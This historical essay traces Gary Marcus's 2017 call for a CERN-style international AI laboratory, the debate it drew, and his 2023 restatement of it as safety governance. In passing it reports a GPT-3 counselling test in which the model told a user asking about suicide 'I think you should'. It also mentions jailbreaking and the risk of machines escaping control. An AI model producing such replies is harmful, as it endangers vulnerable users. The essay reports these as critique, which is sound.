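# Gary Marcus's 2017 call for a CERN for AI

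## Why Marcus thought AI research was stuck in 2017

In July 2017 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *The New York Times* that research on artificial intelligence (AI) was stuck, and that a large international collaboration modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, could get it moving again. He had suggested the idea the month before at a United Nations summit in Geneva (Intellectual Property Watch, 2017). Marcus thought research was stuck because deep learning, then the dominant technique, could do one part of what intelligence requires, and the field was neglecting the rest.

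Marcus was then a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University who had studied how children acquire language. He had also founded Geometric Intelligence, a startup that tried to make AI systems learn from less data. *NYU's Gary Marcus is an Artificial Intelligence Contrarian* (Joyner, 2017) recounts that Uber bought the startup in December 2016 and that Marcus launched Uber's AI laboratory. He left after four months, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus* (2017), a report on a talk he gave in Beijing that May.

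CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, lies just outside Geneva. Its member states fund it jointly, and physicists from universities around the world share its accelerators, detectors and data. Its main accelerator runs in a ring 27 kilometres around, which is too large for any university to build or staff alone. Marcus described CERN to the summit as thousands of researchers from over 20 countries, "tackling problems that industry might otherwise neglect", according to TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017). Much of his worry about AI was that such problems were being neglected.

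### What deep learning could do by mid-2017

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values from the layer below and passes the result on. "Deep" means only that there are many layers between input and output. To train a network to read handwritten digits, researchers show it thousands of images, each labeled with the digit it shows. An algorithm called back-propagation calculates how much each weight contributed to each error, and gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After enough rounds, most inputs produce the right output. In *Deep Learning*, his fullest statement of the case from this period, Marcus (2018) described the result as a mapping from pixels to the names of objects, from sounds to words, or from an Atari screen to a joystick position.

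Such a network learns which features of an image matter without anyone specifying them. Its lower layers come to respond to edges, higher ones to parts of objects, and the highest to whole objects. Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor and a pioneer of the method, explained this on the morning of the Geneva summit, which was hosted by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017) includes a transcript of the session.

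Deep learning took off in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network with 60 million weights on roughly a million labelled photographs and set a new standard in object recognition. By 2017 it had many other successes. Peter Lee of Microsoft told the summit that speech recognisers now got fewer than one word in twenty wrong in the laboratory. Google had moved its translation service to a neural network in November 2016, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber estimated the improvement at around 50%, according to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017). DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the world's strongest Go players. Bengio described systems that spotted polyps in video of the colon better than the best doctors did.

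### Good at perception, poor at the rest

Marcus accepted these results, but in his afternoon talk in Geneva, which ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017) also transcribes, he questioned how much of intelligence they covered. Deep learning had become good at perception, but mainly at one part of it, sorting things into categories. Intelligence also takes common sense, analogy, language and reasoning, and he saw little progress in those. He showed a captioning system that correctly described a photograph of young people playing frisbee but described another picture as a refrigerator full of food and drinks, a mistake no person would make.

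Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of deep learning, had proposed as a rule of thumb that if a person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. Marcus called this half right, because developers also needed an enormous amount of directly relevant data. They can get that data for Go, where a program can play as many games as needed under rules that never change, but not for politics.

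He also disputed the repeated claims of exponential progress that morning. Chess programs' scores showed a steep curve, he said, but nobody had comparable data for what he called strong AI, meaning general-purpose intelligence rather than a system built for one task. He saw a flat line from Eliza, a 1960s chat program, to Siri and Alexa. His claim of a flat line is weaker than his claim about the missing data, because without a way to measure general intelligence in machines, nobody could show that it had stayed flat.

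Marcus thought the rest of AI had lagged partly because machine learning had no equivalent of ordinary software engineering, in which programmers build small modules, test them, and combine them into larger ones whose behaviour they can predict. He borrowed an example from Google's Peter Norvig, in which a model passes its test on Tuesday and still seems fine on Thursday, but fails at Christmas because the assumptions behind the data no longer hold. "We have no procedures for reliably building complex cognitive systems yet," Marcus told the summit. Synced reported that he had made the same point in Beijing about debugging, testing and making small changes.

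Marcus also thought AI research was stuck because researchers assumed that a machine should learn everything from scratch. His counterexample was a baby ibex on a mountainside. It cannot learn to climb by trial and error if its first fall kills it, so evolution must have built in much of the skill. He believed the same of human infants and language, and concluded that intelligent machines would need more innate structure than their designers were willing to give them.

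Marcus feared that the whole field of AI could get trapped in a local minimum. In the mathematics of training, this is a setting of the weights from which every small change makes things worse, although a much better setting exists further off. Gradient descent can end there. Similarly, researchers might keep refining one accessible class of models because each refinement brought results, and pass up riskier work that might lead further. He thought AI was stuck in the sense that results kept arriving, but from work on the wrong class of models. He had held some version of this view since 2012, when he wrote in *The New Yorker* that deep learning was only part of the challenge. In Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, he says he knows of no earlier warning that deep learning alone would not be a panacea.

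### Four of the ten concerns

The 2018 paper lists ten concerns. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) compares the list to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's survey of AI's failings in an earlier round of the same argument. Six of the concerns are trouble with hierarchical structure (such as clauses within sentences), trouble with inferences that go beyond a text, opacity, confusion of correlation with cause, dependence on a stable world, and the engineering problem described above. The other four bear most on the case for a new kind of laboratory.

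Marcus thought deep learning needed too much data. He gave the example of a "schmister", which he defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A reader given this definition can say at once whether a friend has one, without any training examples. In an experiment that Marcus and colleagues published in 1999, seven-month-old infants heard two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as *la ta ta* and then recognised the pattern in syllables they had never heard. The networks of 2017 could not learn from a verbal definition and worked best with thousands or millions of examples. Hinton shared part of this worry. He and his co-authors had warned that image networks might need exponentially more labelled data to cope with new viewpoints.

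The networks also generalized poorly to new cases. DeepMind's Atari system appeared to discover that digging a tunnel through the wall is the best way to win the brick-breaking game *Breakout*. But a successor system failed when researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle up slightly or placed a wall mid-screen. Marcus inferred that the system had never had a concept of a wall, only responses that suited the screens it had seen. Robin Jia and Percy Liang found a similar weakness in 16 question-answering models. Adding one irrelevant sentence to the passages cut the models' average accuracy from 75% to 36%.

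Some of the evidence against Marcus's view came from the same summit. Lee reported that Microsoft's English speech recogniser got better at English when the company also trained it on Portuguese. So knowledge did transfer, at least between tasks as similar as recognising two languages. But Lee also said that a model built for one type of medical scanner mostly did not work on another, which is closer to the failure Marcus had in mind.

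The third of these concerns was that deep learning made little use of what people already know. When a Facebook team trained a network to predict whether towers of blocks would fall, they did not give it Newton's laws; it approximated the physics from pixels. Marcus attributed this partly to researchers' preference for systems that learned everything themselves, and partly to a technical difficulty. A network stores correlations between features, and it has no obvious place for a statement like "all men are mortal". He thought the culture of machine-learning contests made matters worse, because a contest supplies all the data needed to solve its problem. People can work out whether a salad can be made from a polyester shirt without having seen an example, and no contest dataset contains the answer. As far as he knew in January 2018, nobody had tried to tackle such questions with deep learning.

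Finally, the networks' answers could not be trusted. Networks had mistaken yellow and black stripes for a school bus, lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs, and a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. Researchers had known of this weakness since 2013 and had found no robust fix. Bengio showed the summit a picture of a dog that a network labelled an ostrich after a slight change to the pixels. At a seminar in November 2017, covered in MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI’s Limitations* (2017), Marcus said that 80% accuracy might be enough for advertising or recommendations but not for medical diagnosis or driverless cars.

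### The identity function

Marcus traced many of these failures to a single weakness, which he had demonstrated in 1997 with a small experiment. He trained simple networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns its input unchanged. The networks received each number in binary, with one unit per digit. He trained them only on even numbers, then tested them on odd numbers too.

Every even number in binary ends in 0. The networks learned the training examples and copied new even numbers correctly, but they got the odd ones wrong: given 15, they answered 14. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, gave typical results for four-digit inputs, among them these:

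| Input | A person's answer | Typical network output |
|---|---|---|
| 1110 (even) | 1110 | 1110 |
| 0110 (even) | 0110 | 0110 |
| 0011 (odd) | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1001 (odd) | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 (odd) | 1111 | 1110 |

Back-propagation changes each connection in proportion to the value of the unit it comes from. The last input unit is 0 in every training example, so its outgoing connections never change from their random starting values. The last output unit should also give 0 every time in training, so it learns to give 0 whatever the input. Each output unit has its own separate connections, so learning to copy the other digits doesn't help with the last one. Adding more hidden units or layers did not change the result.

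The network has arguably made no mistake, since "copy the first three digits, then write 0" fits the training examples exactly as well as "copy everything". People prefer the second rule because they assume that all the positions in a row of digits work alike. That assumption has to come from somewhere other than the examples, which is close to Marcus's point. Deep learning already relied on one built-in assumption of this kind. Convolution, a way of wiring image networks, guarantees that an object counts as the same object wherever it appears in the picture. Marcus wanted many more such assumptions, and more general ones.

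A better objection is that a toy network from 1997 is weak evidence about the much larger ones of 2017. Marcus granted that the outcome depends heavily on how one encodes the problem and that many tricks would fix this particular case. He also cited newer work by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who in 2017 tested recurrent networks, the kind then standard for language. Those networks generalised well when the test resembled the training data but failed badly when they had to combine familiar parts systematically.

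### The hybrid alternative

Marcus proposed supplementing deep learning, not abandoning it. In the 2018 paper he compared it to a power screwdriver, useful in a toolbox that also needs hammers and wrenches. He most wanted to add symbol manipulation, the basis of ordinary computer programs and of most AI research before the 2010s. A program that contains the line y = x + 2 gives the right answer for every number, including numbers nobody has ever typed in, because x is a variable that can take any value, so the identity problem disappears. Symbolic systems lack a good way of learning from experience, which neural networks excel at. Systems that combine the two are called hybrid or neurosymbolic.

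By February 2020 he had turned this into a research programme with four parts. The first was the hybrid architecture. The second was a large store of abstract knowledge, much of it about causes. For example, if a bottle of liquid breaks, some of the liquid will probably escape, whatever the size of the bottle or the type of drink. He expected machines to learn most of this knowledge, within a framework that might be partly innate. The third was a means of reasoning over that knowledge, and the fourth was what he called cognitive models, running records of who and what is in a situation and how it changes. He illustrated the lack of such models with GPT-2, a text-predicting network from OpenAI. When given a prompt in which six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-2 gave the number of frogs as seventeen.

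The evidence that hybrids would do better was weaker than the evidence that deep learning fell short. Marcus could point to Google Search, which combined neural networks with a symbolic database of facts, and to AlphaGo, which paired its networks with a conventional search through possible moves and played worse without it. But these were successes at retrieval and a board game, not at common sense. The main precedent for common sense was CYC, a project that had put thousands of person-years since 1984 into writing everyday knowledge in logical form, and Marcus admitted that its results had not been compelling. He described hybrids as necessary for robust intelligence but not sufficient.

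### The reply that learning would close the gaps

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich responded to Marcus's 2018 paper by listing components that deep learning had already developed, such as convolution and memory units. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, called Dietterich "exactly right" and suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, according to Synced (2018). LeCun also said Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations.

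Supervised learning needs a human label on every example. LeCun wanted to train networks on video by having them predict the next frame, which requires no labels because the video itself supplies the answer. The supply of training data would then be almost unlimited. If Marcus's concerns were really about labels, this would resolve them without abandoning deep learning. Marcus told the Geneva audience that he wished LeCun luck but doubted it would work. He explained in 2018 that a network trained this way would still need a lot of data, would still have no explicit variables, and would be no closer to open-ended inference.

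Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), gave a more general form of the reply in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He wrote that over 70 years, general methods that exploit more computing power had far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. Marcus answered that Sutton's examples were games, speech recognition and object classification, which are closed problems, whereas common sense is open-ended. He cited Meena, a Google chatbot trained on almost ten times as much text as GPT-2, which in one conversation named the same band as its favourite and its least favourite. Marcus's view was a reasonable reading of the systems of early 2020, but it was also a prediction about still larger ones, which was tested when later language models were built.

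Bengio agreed with Marcus in 2017 that AI had a long way to go. He told the summit that it was "very, very far from human level" and that pretty much all its major breakthroughs depended on supervised learning. Schmidhuber, speaking the same morning, had no doubt that machines would match people within a few decades. But Bengio and Marcus disagreed on the remedy. Bengio's laboratory was working on learning without labels, and after he and Marcus debated in December 2019, he told Marcus that he was betting on variants of deep learning to achieve something like symbolic reasoning by other means. Hinton had also called for new methods, but he said that European investment in hybrids would be a "huge mistake".

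## The proposed laboratory and the first replies, 2017 to 2022

Marcus's criticism of deep learning, even if correct, did not show that AI needed its own CERN. His case also depended on an argument about who pays for research and who ends up owning the results, which he made over a few months in 2017 in an interview, a speech and then the op-ed.

### From the interview to the op-ed

In an interview with Alice Lloyd George, an investor who hosted the technology podcast *The Flux*, Marcus imagined a consortium with $7 billion to spend. The episode is undated but probably dates from spring 2017, before the Geneva summit. According to *The Flux*, they discussed how hard it was for AI startups to compete with Google's resources, and why corporations were not focused on what society needs from AI.

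In Geneva on 7 June, Marcus spoke last on his panel, after talks on human rights and disability. He ended with a proposal based on three premises, which ITU's *Transformations on the Horizon* (2017) records in rough captions. He thought strong AI would need psychologists, classical AI researchers, neural network researchers and specialists in security and program verification to work together. He thought AI should ideally be a public good but was on course to belong to one corporation or a handful of people. He also suspected that neither companies nor universities, as they then worked, could reach the next generation of AI. He then offered nearby CERN as a model.

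Marcus was fairly tentative. In TelecomTV's cleaner version of the speech, he said it "may be" that no existing approach to research can reach the goal efficiently, and that "maybe" AI needs a model like CERN.

The op-ed followed on 29 July. In a passage quoted in Machinocene's *CERN for AI*, Marcus wrote that he looked "with envy" at physicists and their huge, well-funded collaboration. According to a summary by reframe Tech, a German technology site, he also complained that much AI research had unambitious goals. The account of his institutional argument below draws on the Geneva sessions and on such quotations and summaries, not on the op-ed itself.

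### The argument for an institution

Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some problems, including strong AI and perhaps the cure for cancer, are too complex for any one laboratory.
2. Companies neglect work that does not pay, and academics each look for a niche of their own, so neither group will solve these problems.
3. If companies do succeed, a few of them will own the result.
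4. So a public, international and interdisciplinary body should do the work and share what it finds.

Marcus supported the claim about complexity by comparing AI to the human brain, which he said no individual could understand. This shows that many people have to contribute, but not that they have to work in the same institution. Formal logic, which most people would count as a component of general intelligence, came from people who died centuries before anyone built a computer. Scientists who have never met often combine their work through journals.

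Marcus had a stronger argument about combining components. He had told the summit that nobody had reliable procedures for building complex cognitive systems, and a researcher who is rewarded for a distinctive niche has little reason to spend years making other people's components work together. A large team in one place might do this better, but a company could also assemble such a team, and DeepMind had already built a hybrid system in AlphaGo.

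Economists had argued since about 1960 that firms underinvest in basic research because much of the benefit goes to others. Marcus made a more pointed version of this argument on the last day of the summit, when he said that solving cancer required work that would not happen in companies whose main goal was to sell advertisements. ITU's *Investments, Economic Aspects and Designing the Future* (2017) records the exchange.

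Cancer was an awkward example, though, because companies were working on it. Neil Sahota of IBM told the same session that its Watson system had started in healthcare with cancer research. Two days earlier, on Marcus's own panel, IBM's Francesca Rossi had described a project on the nerve disease ALS, in which a machine ranked genes for doctors to examine. Eight of its top ten correlated with the disease, and five of those were new. Marcus could still point to a much narrower gap, which is more defensible than the claim that companies neglect medicine. These systems found patterns in data, but he wanted one that could read the scientific literature and integrate it. A panellist who was evidently Marcus called existing systems "basically illiterate".

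His claims about neglect and ownership are also in some tension. If corporate laboratories cannot build strong AI, they will not end up owning it. The claims are compatible only if companies are slow rather than incapable, or if they can secure exclusive rights to the components before anyone combines them. Marcus seems to have had something like the second possibility in mind. He told the summit that Google was patenting very basic ideas in AI, and that a startup had to wonder whether Google would sue it over an idea twice as old as Google.

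The argument is weakest at its conclusion. Even if important research is going undone and the public should own the results, governments could respond with ordinary grants to many small groups, a national laboratory, rules on patents, or a prize. At the closing session, Marcus Shingles, who ran the XPRIZE Foundation, mentioned a suggestion made at breakfast that morning for a global competition on machine reading, the problem Gary Marcus kept returning to. A prize costs little if nobody wins, and the organiser does not need to know in advance which method will work.

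A central laboratory needs someone to set its programme. The obvious warning in 2017 was the Human Brain Project, a European effort that its founder, Henry Markram, had promoted as a CERN for the brain. In 2014, a year after it began, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter protesting against its narrow aims and its management. A single large institution could get stuck in the same kind of local minimum that Marcus feared for the whole field, with much of the field's public money committed to it.

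### Whether the argument needs the diagnosis

Much of this, including the argument from neglect, depends on whether deep learning was as limited as Marcus believed. If larger networks trained on more data were going to reach strong AI anyway, companies were already doing the necessary research, and the work they neglected did not matter much.

The argument from ownership does not depend on Marcus's doubts about deep learning. If anything, it is stronger if he was wrong, since a few companies would then own a technology that worked. Someone who thought deep learning would scale to general intelligence could have supported a CERN for AI in 2017 for that reason alone, but would have wanted a different laboratory, with a lot of computing power and less emphasis on innate structure.

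The diagnosis also does not justify a CERN by itself. If the field had too little variety, fifty small laboratories with unfashionable ideas might provide more of it than one big one. Marcus needed the further claim that the neglected problems were too large for small groups. A panellist, almost certainly Marcus, made that claim on the last day. He doubted that a fully decentralised approach could produce anything as complicated as machine reading, because the field was already decentralised and had made no progress on reading or common sense in 60 years. But that record has at least two possible explanations. The groups may have been too small, or nobody may have had the right idea yet, in which case one large laboratory would not obviously have helped.

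### What Marcus left open

In Geneva, Marcus gave no budget, list of members, system of governance or research programme. The only figure attached to the idea in 2017 was the $7 billion from the interview, enough to fund CERN for about six years.

An AI laboratory could have borrowed CERN's answers to these questions. CERN's member states contribute roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on its governing council. This arrangement might not work for AI, however. Governments lose little by sharing results from particle physics because it has few commercial or military uses, but strong AI would have many of both. Marcus did not discuss whether rival powers would join, or what would happen if one wanted to keep a discovery to itself.

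Another panellist, the roboticist Robin Murphy, was more specific about what collaboration requires. She wanted the people with the problem to put forward a real project, researchers to have open access to it, and everyone to commit for at least ten years. She did not want researchers to "swoop down" with a solution and then move on.

Marcus admitted that he didn't know what to work on. In the same speech he asked for something like Charity Navigator, a website that rates charities for donors, that would help AI researchers see where their work could do the most good. This is an odd request to pair with a proposal for a vast laboratory like CERN, whose physicists mostly know which particles and forces they want to study before they build the machine.

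The closest Marcus came to an agenda was a focus on medicine. When the moderator asked each panellist for an AI solution in five words, he offered automated scientific reasoning for healthcare. He recalled in 2023 that his focus in 2017 had been medicine and not AI safety, and the transcripts support this. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell spent much of his talk at the summit on risks, but Marcus did not use safety as a reason for the laboratory.

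### The replies in Geneva

The best-known reply to Marcus's call, a question about who would pay for it, appears not to have been about his proposal. *Panellists At UN* (Kenny, 2017), a news report, attributes the question to Robert Opp, who led innovation at the UN's World Food Programme, and places it directly after Marcus's call for an institution like CERN. According to ITU's captions, the question came earlier in the session, before Marcus had brought up CERN that day, and concerned AI projects for development in general. The speaker also appears not to have been Opp, who spoke next and agreed that incentives mattered. It was still a fair question to ask of Marcus.

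A group of participants proposed that AI should be open source and free of patents, and a panellist asked what incentive anyone would have to work on it without licensing fees. Marcus's proposed laboratory would provide one by paying its researchers whether or not anyone bought the results, though governments would have to fund the salaries.

At least one group in the room liked the idea. Its spokesman listed four principles. The third was decentralised research, and the fourth was presumably a "kind of CERN for AI", with the UN leading the research, though the captions read "kind concern for AI". Nobody asked how the last two would fit together.

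At the closing session, Russell objected that physicists had set up CERN because they needed a $65 billion machine that no university could afford. AI needed no such machine, he said, and so did not need an institution built around one. He was more worried that many useful applications of AI disappear after the research succeeds because no organisation exists to maintain them, and he wanted the summit to plan for that.

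A member of the audience, clearly Marcus since he referred to "my talk", corrected the figure to $7.5 billion and rejected the reasoning. ITU's *Applying AI for Good* (2017) records him answering that the purpose was collaboration and a public share in the ownership of AI, so the price of the equipment was "not really the relevant measure". Kenny reported that Marcus agreed with Russell about equipment. Marcus allowed that AI might not need a multibillion-dollar machine, but did not accept that this counted against the proposal.

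Marcus was closer to right about the history. European governments founded CERN in 1954, more than half a century before its largest accelerator started up. They did so partly to rebuild European physics after the war and stop its scientists leaving for America, and CERN's first machines were far cheaper than that accelerator. But a stronger version of Russell's point is that a shared accelerator gives physicists a reason to stay in the collaboration even when they disagree, because they cannot do their experiments anywhere else. In 2017 an AI researcher who fell out with the management could leave and keep working with a laptop and some rented computing time. The cost of computing later weakened this objection considerably.

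Russell then conceded more than he had at first. He agreed that major progress in AI should remain in the public domain, but said it "remains to be seen" whether a new institution with a very large number of researchers was the way to achieve that. He rejected Marcus's claim that the field had made no progress towards strong AI. The moderator cut him off because people had planes to catch.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used his last 30 seconds to recommend groups like the Partnership on AI. Researchers at Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Facebook had started it, and Apple had joined later. It brought companies and civil society groups together to agree on good practice. It addressed few of Marcus's concerns, because it did not run a laboratory or change who owned AI.

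### Diffusion and the European proposals

Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student at the University of California, argued for spreading research out. That October he attended a machine-learning workshop in Armenia and blogged about it in "Embracing the Diffusion of AI Research in Yerevan, Armenia". The extracts in *Approximately Correct* (2017), a report by the news site PanARMENIAN, do not mention Marcus or CERN, but they favour the opposite of what the op-ed proposed. Lipton thought that the future of AI research in Armenia depended less on invited guests than on the country's students. He expected thousands of promising students to graduate over the next few years, and thought that as science grew more decentralised they might be able to compete globally, and might even have an advantage because of high rents in San Francisco and London.

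This is a good reason to doubt that talent has to move to one place, but a weaker reply to the rest of Marcus's argument. Students in Yerevan who learn the same methods from the same papers as students in California add people to the field, but not necessarily different ideas. CERN is also less centralised than the comparison suggests. Most of the physicists who use it work for universities elsewhere, so a similar AI laboratory in Geneva could have had many Armenians on its projects.

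In her 2019 survey of the European Union's AI ecosystem, Charlotte Stix traced the call for a CERN for AI to "a single advocate" and gave its status as unclear. She also described it as pan-European, whereas Marcus had asked for a global body. This changed the idea's purpose, because a European laboratory would be one competitor in a race that a global one was supposed to make less important.

The two European plans that did gather support both appeared in 2018, and both were openly competitive. They aimed to keep researchers from leaving for American companies and universities. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, was to be a network of top-level sites for machine learning. CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, covered all of AI, including the symbolic methods that Marcus thought the field was neglecting.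 Its founders proposed a network of existing laboratories with a central hub that they compared to CERN.

CLAIRE was therefore closer to Marcus's scientific views and to CERN's design, while ELLIS focused on the branch of AI that he thought already got too much attention. Neither was designed mainly to address his worry about corporate ownership. By 2022 both existed as networks, but CLAIRE's hub was still only a plan. Networks cost much less to start than a laboratory because their members already have buildings and salaries.

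### Who thought of it first

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, credits Marcus with proposing a CERN for AI at the 2017 summit. He did propose it there, but if the Lloyd George interview dates from that spring, he had already suggested a version of the idea. He had also given a talk at CERN before the interview, and TEDxCERN's *Gary F. Marcus* introduces him as someone who wants to build a human mind from scratch.

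Someone had probably made the comparison before Marcus, though this is hard to establish. Scientists seeking money for large projects have often invoked CERN, as Markram did for the brain. It is safer to say that Marcus made the first well-known call for a CERN for AI, and that people who later took up the phrase usually trace it to him.

### The 2021 interview

Marcus was still associated with CERN four years after the op-ed. Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), his podcast interview with Anja Kaspersen, opens by asking what AI can learn from particle physics and CERN.

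Marcus's diagnosis had hardly changed. He compared the field to a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight, and the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and other large language models, to the most powerful streetlight ever made. He still wanted more money and effort to go into broadening research. He criticized the field's culture more harshly than he had in Geneva, saying that the people in charge were bitter about having once been ignored and were now rejecting other people's ideas.

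One of his claims was soon out of date. He said that the problem of toxic output from such models would never be solved, partly because nobody could simply tell GPT to stop. In January 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback to follow instructions, which produced less toxic text when told to be respectful. Instructions could clearly do some of what Marcus had ruled out, though the problem remained.

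His examples had changed more than his diagnosis. In 2017 he had talked about a machine that could read cancer papers, but now he talked about harm from existing systems and said he did not know whether AI had so far done more good than harm. He described a test of GPT-3 as a counsellor, in which a user asked whether they should kill themselves and the system answered, "I think you should."

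## The proposal restated as AI safety, 2023

In 2017 Marcus wanted an international institution because he worried that AI research was getting nowhere. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he wanted one because he worried about what unreliable systems would do now that companies were putting them in front of a hundred million people. He still doubted the methods in 2023. In GZERO Media's podcast interview *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus*, he called large language models "special in their unreliability".

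The old worry and the new one are compatible, because companies can sell a lot of AI even if the field is stuck on the wrong method. In May 2023 Marcus gave a talk at the International Monetary Fund. His slides, *AI isn’t over yet nor yet in the right place*, describe a bleak future in which the field gets stuck on language models and never invents anything more reliable, while a few companies become more powerful than states.

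### An agency for AI, April 2023

Marcus set out the new proposal twice that April. In his TED talk, *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023), he called for a global nonprofit organisation to regulate the technology. According to Video Highlight's summary of the talk, he thought it critical that the organisation do both governance and research. For governance, companies might have to release language models in phases, as drug companies do with new medicines, and first make a safety case, an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms. For research, scientists would build tools to deal with the new risks.

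Marcus named the organisation the International Agency for AI in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, an *Economist* article he wrote with Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford. Governments, large technology companies, non-profits, academics and "society at large" would guide the agency, which would look for "governance and technical solutions". The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI* lists the problems they assigned to it, including election interference, the design of new toxins, privacy and fairness. Marcus and Reuel complained that countries had passed 37 regulations mentioning AI in a year with little coordination.

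In a passage quoted in Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*, Marcus and Reuel suggest that the agency could both develop tools against misinformation and consider how governments might penalise people who spread it widely.

Both of their precedents, however, were bodies that write or check rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a gentler model, sets standards and advises governments. Robert Wright (2023), in *The world's very big AI test*, discussed the article alongside a *Financial Times* piece from the week before that suggested something closer to CERN, putting an intergovernmental organisation in charge of some kinds of AI research.

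Hinton, who had just left Google, hoped that the world's leading scientists would collaborate on ways to control AI. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, Marcus soon welcomed this as support for the *Economist* proposal from an unlikely ally, and asked philanthropists for help. But the collaboration Hinton described sounds more like a laboratory than an agency.

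### The Senate hearing, May 2023

On 16 May Marcus testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he first asked companies to give independent scientists access to their systems before releasing them widely. He said the world might ultimately need "something like CERN: global, international, and neutral, but focused on AI safety".

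He did not elaborate, and the senators did not take him to mean a laboratory. Richard Durbin supposed that CERN was "the international arbiter of nuclear research" and asked which American agency could do the job. Marcus didn't correct him, but answered that the United States probably needed a new cabinet-level organisation, and then brought up the International Agency for AI. Chris Coons also mentioned CERN together with nuclear energy, and suggested the UN panel that assesses climate science as a different model.

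Durbin asked where an international body would get its authority. Marcus said this was probably "over my pay grade". He told Coons that he wasn't qualified to say which model was right, although he wanted the UN and the OECD involved. Altman gave a fuller answer, citing the IAEA as a precedent and arguing that American influence over AI companies and the supply of chips could let the United States set standards that other countries would have to work with.

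When John Kennedy asked for specific rules, Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration runs for medicines, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. He also wanted money for safety research, particularly on AI that could reason about what it was doing. In *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), his written answers of 13 June, he again asked for a global agency and research funding, but not for a shared laboratory like CERN.

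### The October essay

Marcus proposed the laboratory again in October, in "A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI", an essay written shortly before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. He quoted the April description of the agency, including its list of participants, and said he still favoured a CERN for AI safety. He did not say whether the laboratory would be part of the agency, or who would staff and fund it.

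He was clearer about why companies could not do the work alone. Every large technology company was making some effort on safety, he wrote, but together they had not achieved much. He gave three examples, all about the systems of late 2023:

- Nobody could guarantee that a language model would stick to the facts.
- Nobody could guarantee that users would not jailbreak a model, meaning trick it into saying what its developer had forbidden. Researchers had just published a way to do this quickly and automatically.
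- No system could reliably anticipate the harm that might follow from its advice, so AI could not obey even the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids robots to harm people.

He thought the best company method was Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, but he considered it inadequate too.

These examples prove less than Marcus wanted. A guarantee is a very high standard, and GPT-4 could fall short of it and still be, as Altman had told the Senate, more likely to answer truthfully and refuse harmful requests than any other widely deployed model of similar ability. Well-funded companies may also have failed because the problems are hard, in which case a public laboratory might fail too. Marcus needed a reason to think that companies were not really trying. Such a reason is difficult to find for factual errors, because customers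 notice them and a company that fixed them would make money. His case was stronger for harms to people who are not customers, such as voters deceived by a faked recording.

He wrote that many of his original arguments for a CERN for AI still held. Set side by side, the two versions look like this:

| Step | 2017 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Some problems are too complex for one laboratory | The same |
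| Neglect | Companies neglect work that does not pay | Companies work on safety, but for profit and with poor results |
| Ownership | A few companies will own strong AI | Absent |
| Method | Deep learning alone will not produce strong AI | More capable models will not necessarily be safe |
| Remedy | A public laboratory | A laboratory for safety, and global governance |

The restated proposal kept the premise about complexity, with no more support than before. The premise about neglect became less accurate, since companies were now at least working on the problem, but the economic argument for it became stronger. Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, note that safety research is a public good and may therefore be underfunded. The old argument about basic research applies here too, and it is more convincing than the 2017 claim that companies neglected medicine.

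Marcus still worried about ownership, and told the senators that he feared "a kind of technocracy combined with oligarchy". But ownership matters less for a safety laboratory, which should want every company to use its discoveries.

Marcus also complained that the Bletchley summit was concentrating on long-term risk, the possibility that future machines will escape human control. He thought people were right to worry about this, but he did not want it to distract them from what criminals and terrorists could do with existing systems. "We need to consider both current AI risk and AGI risk," he wrote. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly what he had earlier called strong AI. His example of a current risk was the recent election in Slovakia, which faked recordings might have swayed, though he admitted the facts were unclear.

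There was a political reason for this insistence. The bleak future in his IMF slides begins when people who work on safety and people who work on ethics can't agree on anything and Congress gives up. But a laboratory that took on both would have a very broad programme. Measuring misinformation and keeping control of a self-improving machine are different problems, and the laboratory would need some way to divide its money between them.

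### The statement by Bengio and Hinton

Marcus was responding partly to *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a statement that 24 researchers and other experts, including Bengio and Hinton, had published on 24 October 2023. He was pleased that two pioneers of deep learning said some safety problems were unlikely to disappear just because systems became more capable. He also listed the proposals that the statement shared with his and Altman's Senate testimony: review before release, auditing, licensing, international governance and a lot of money for safety research.

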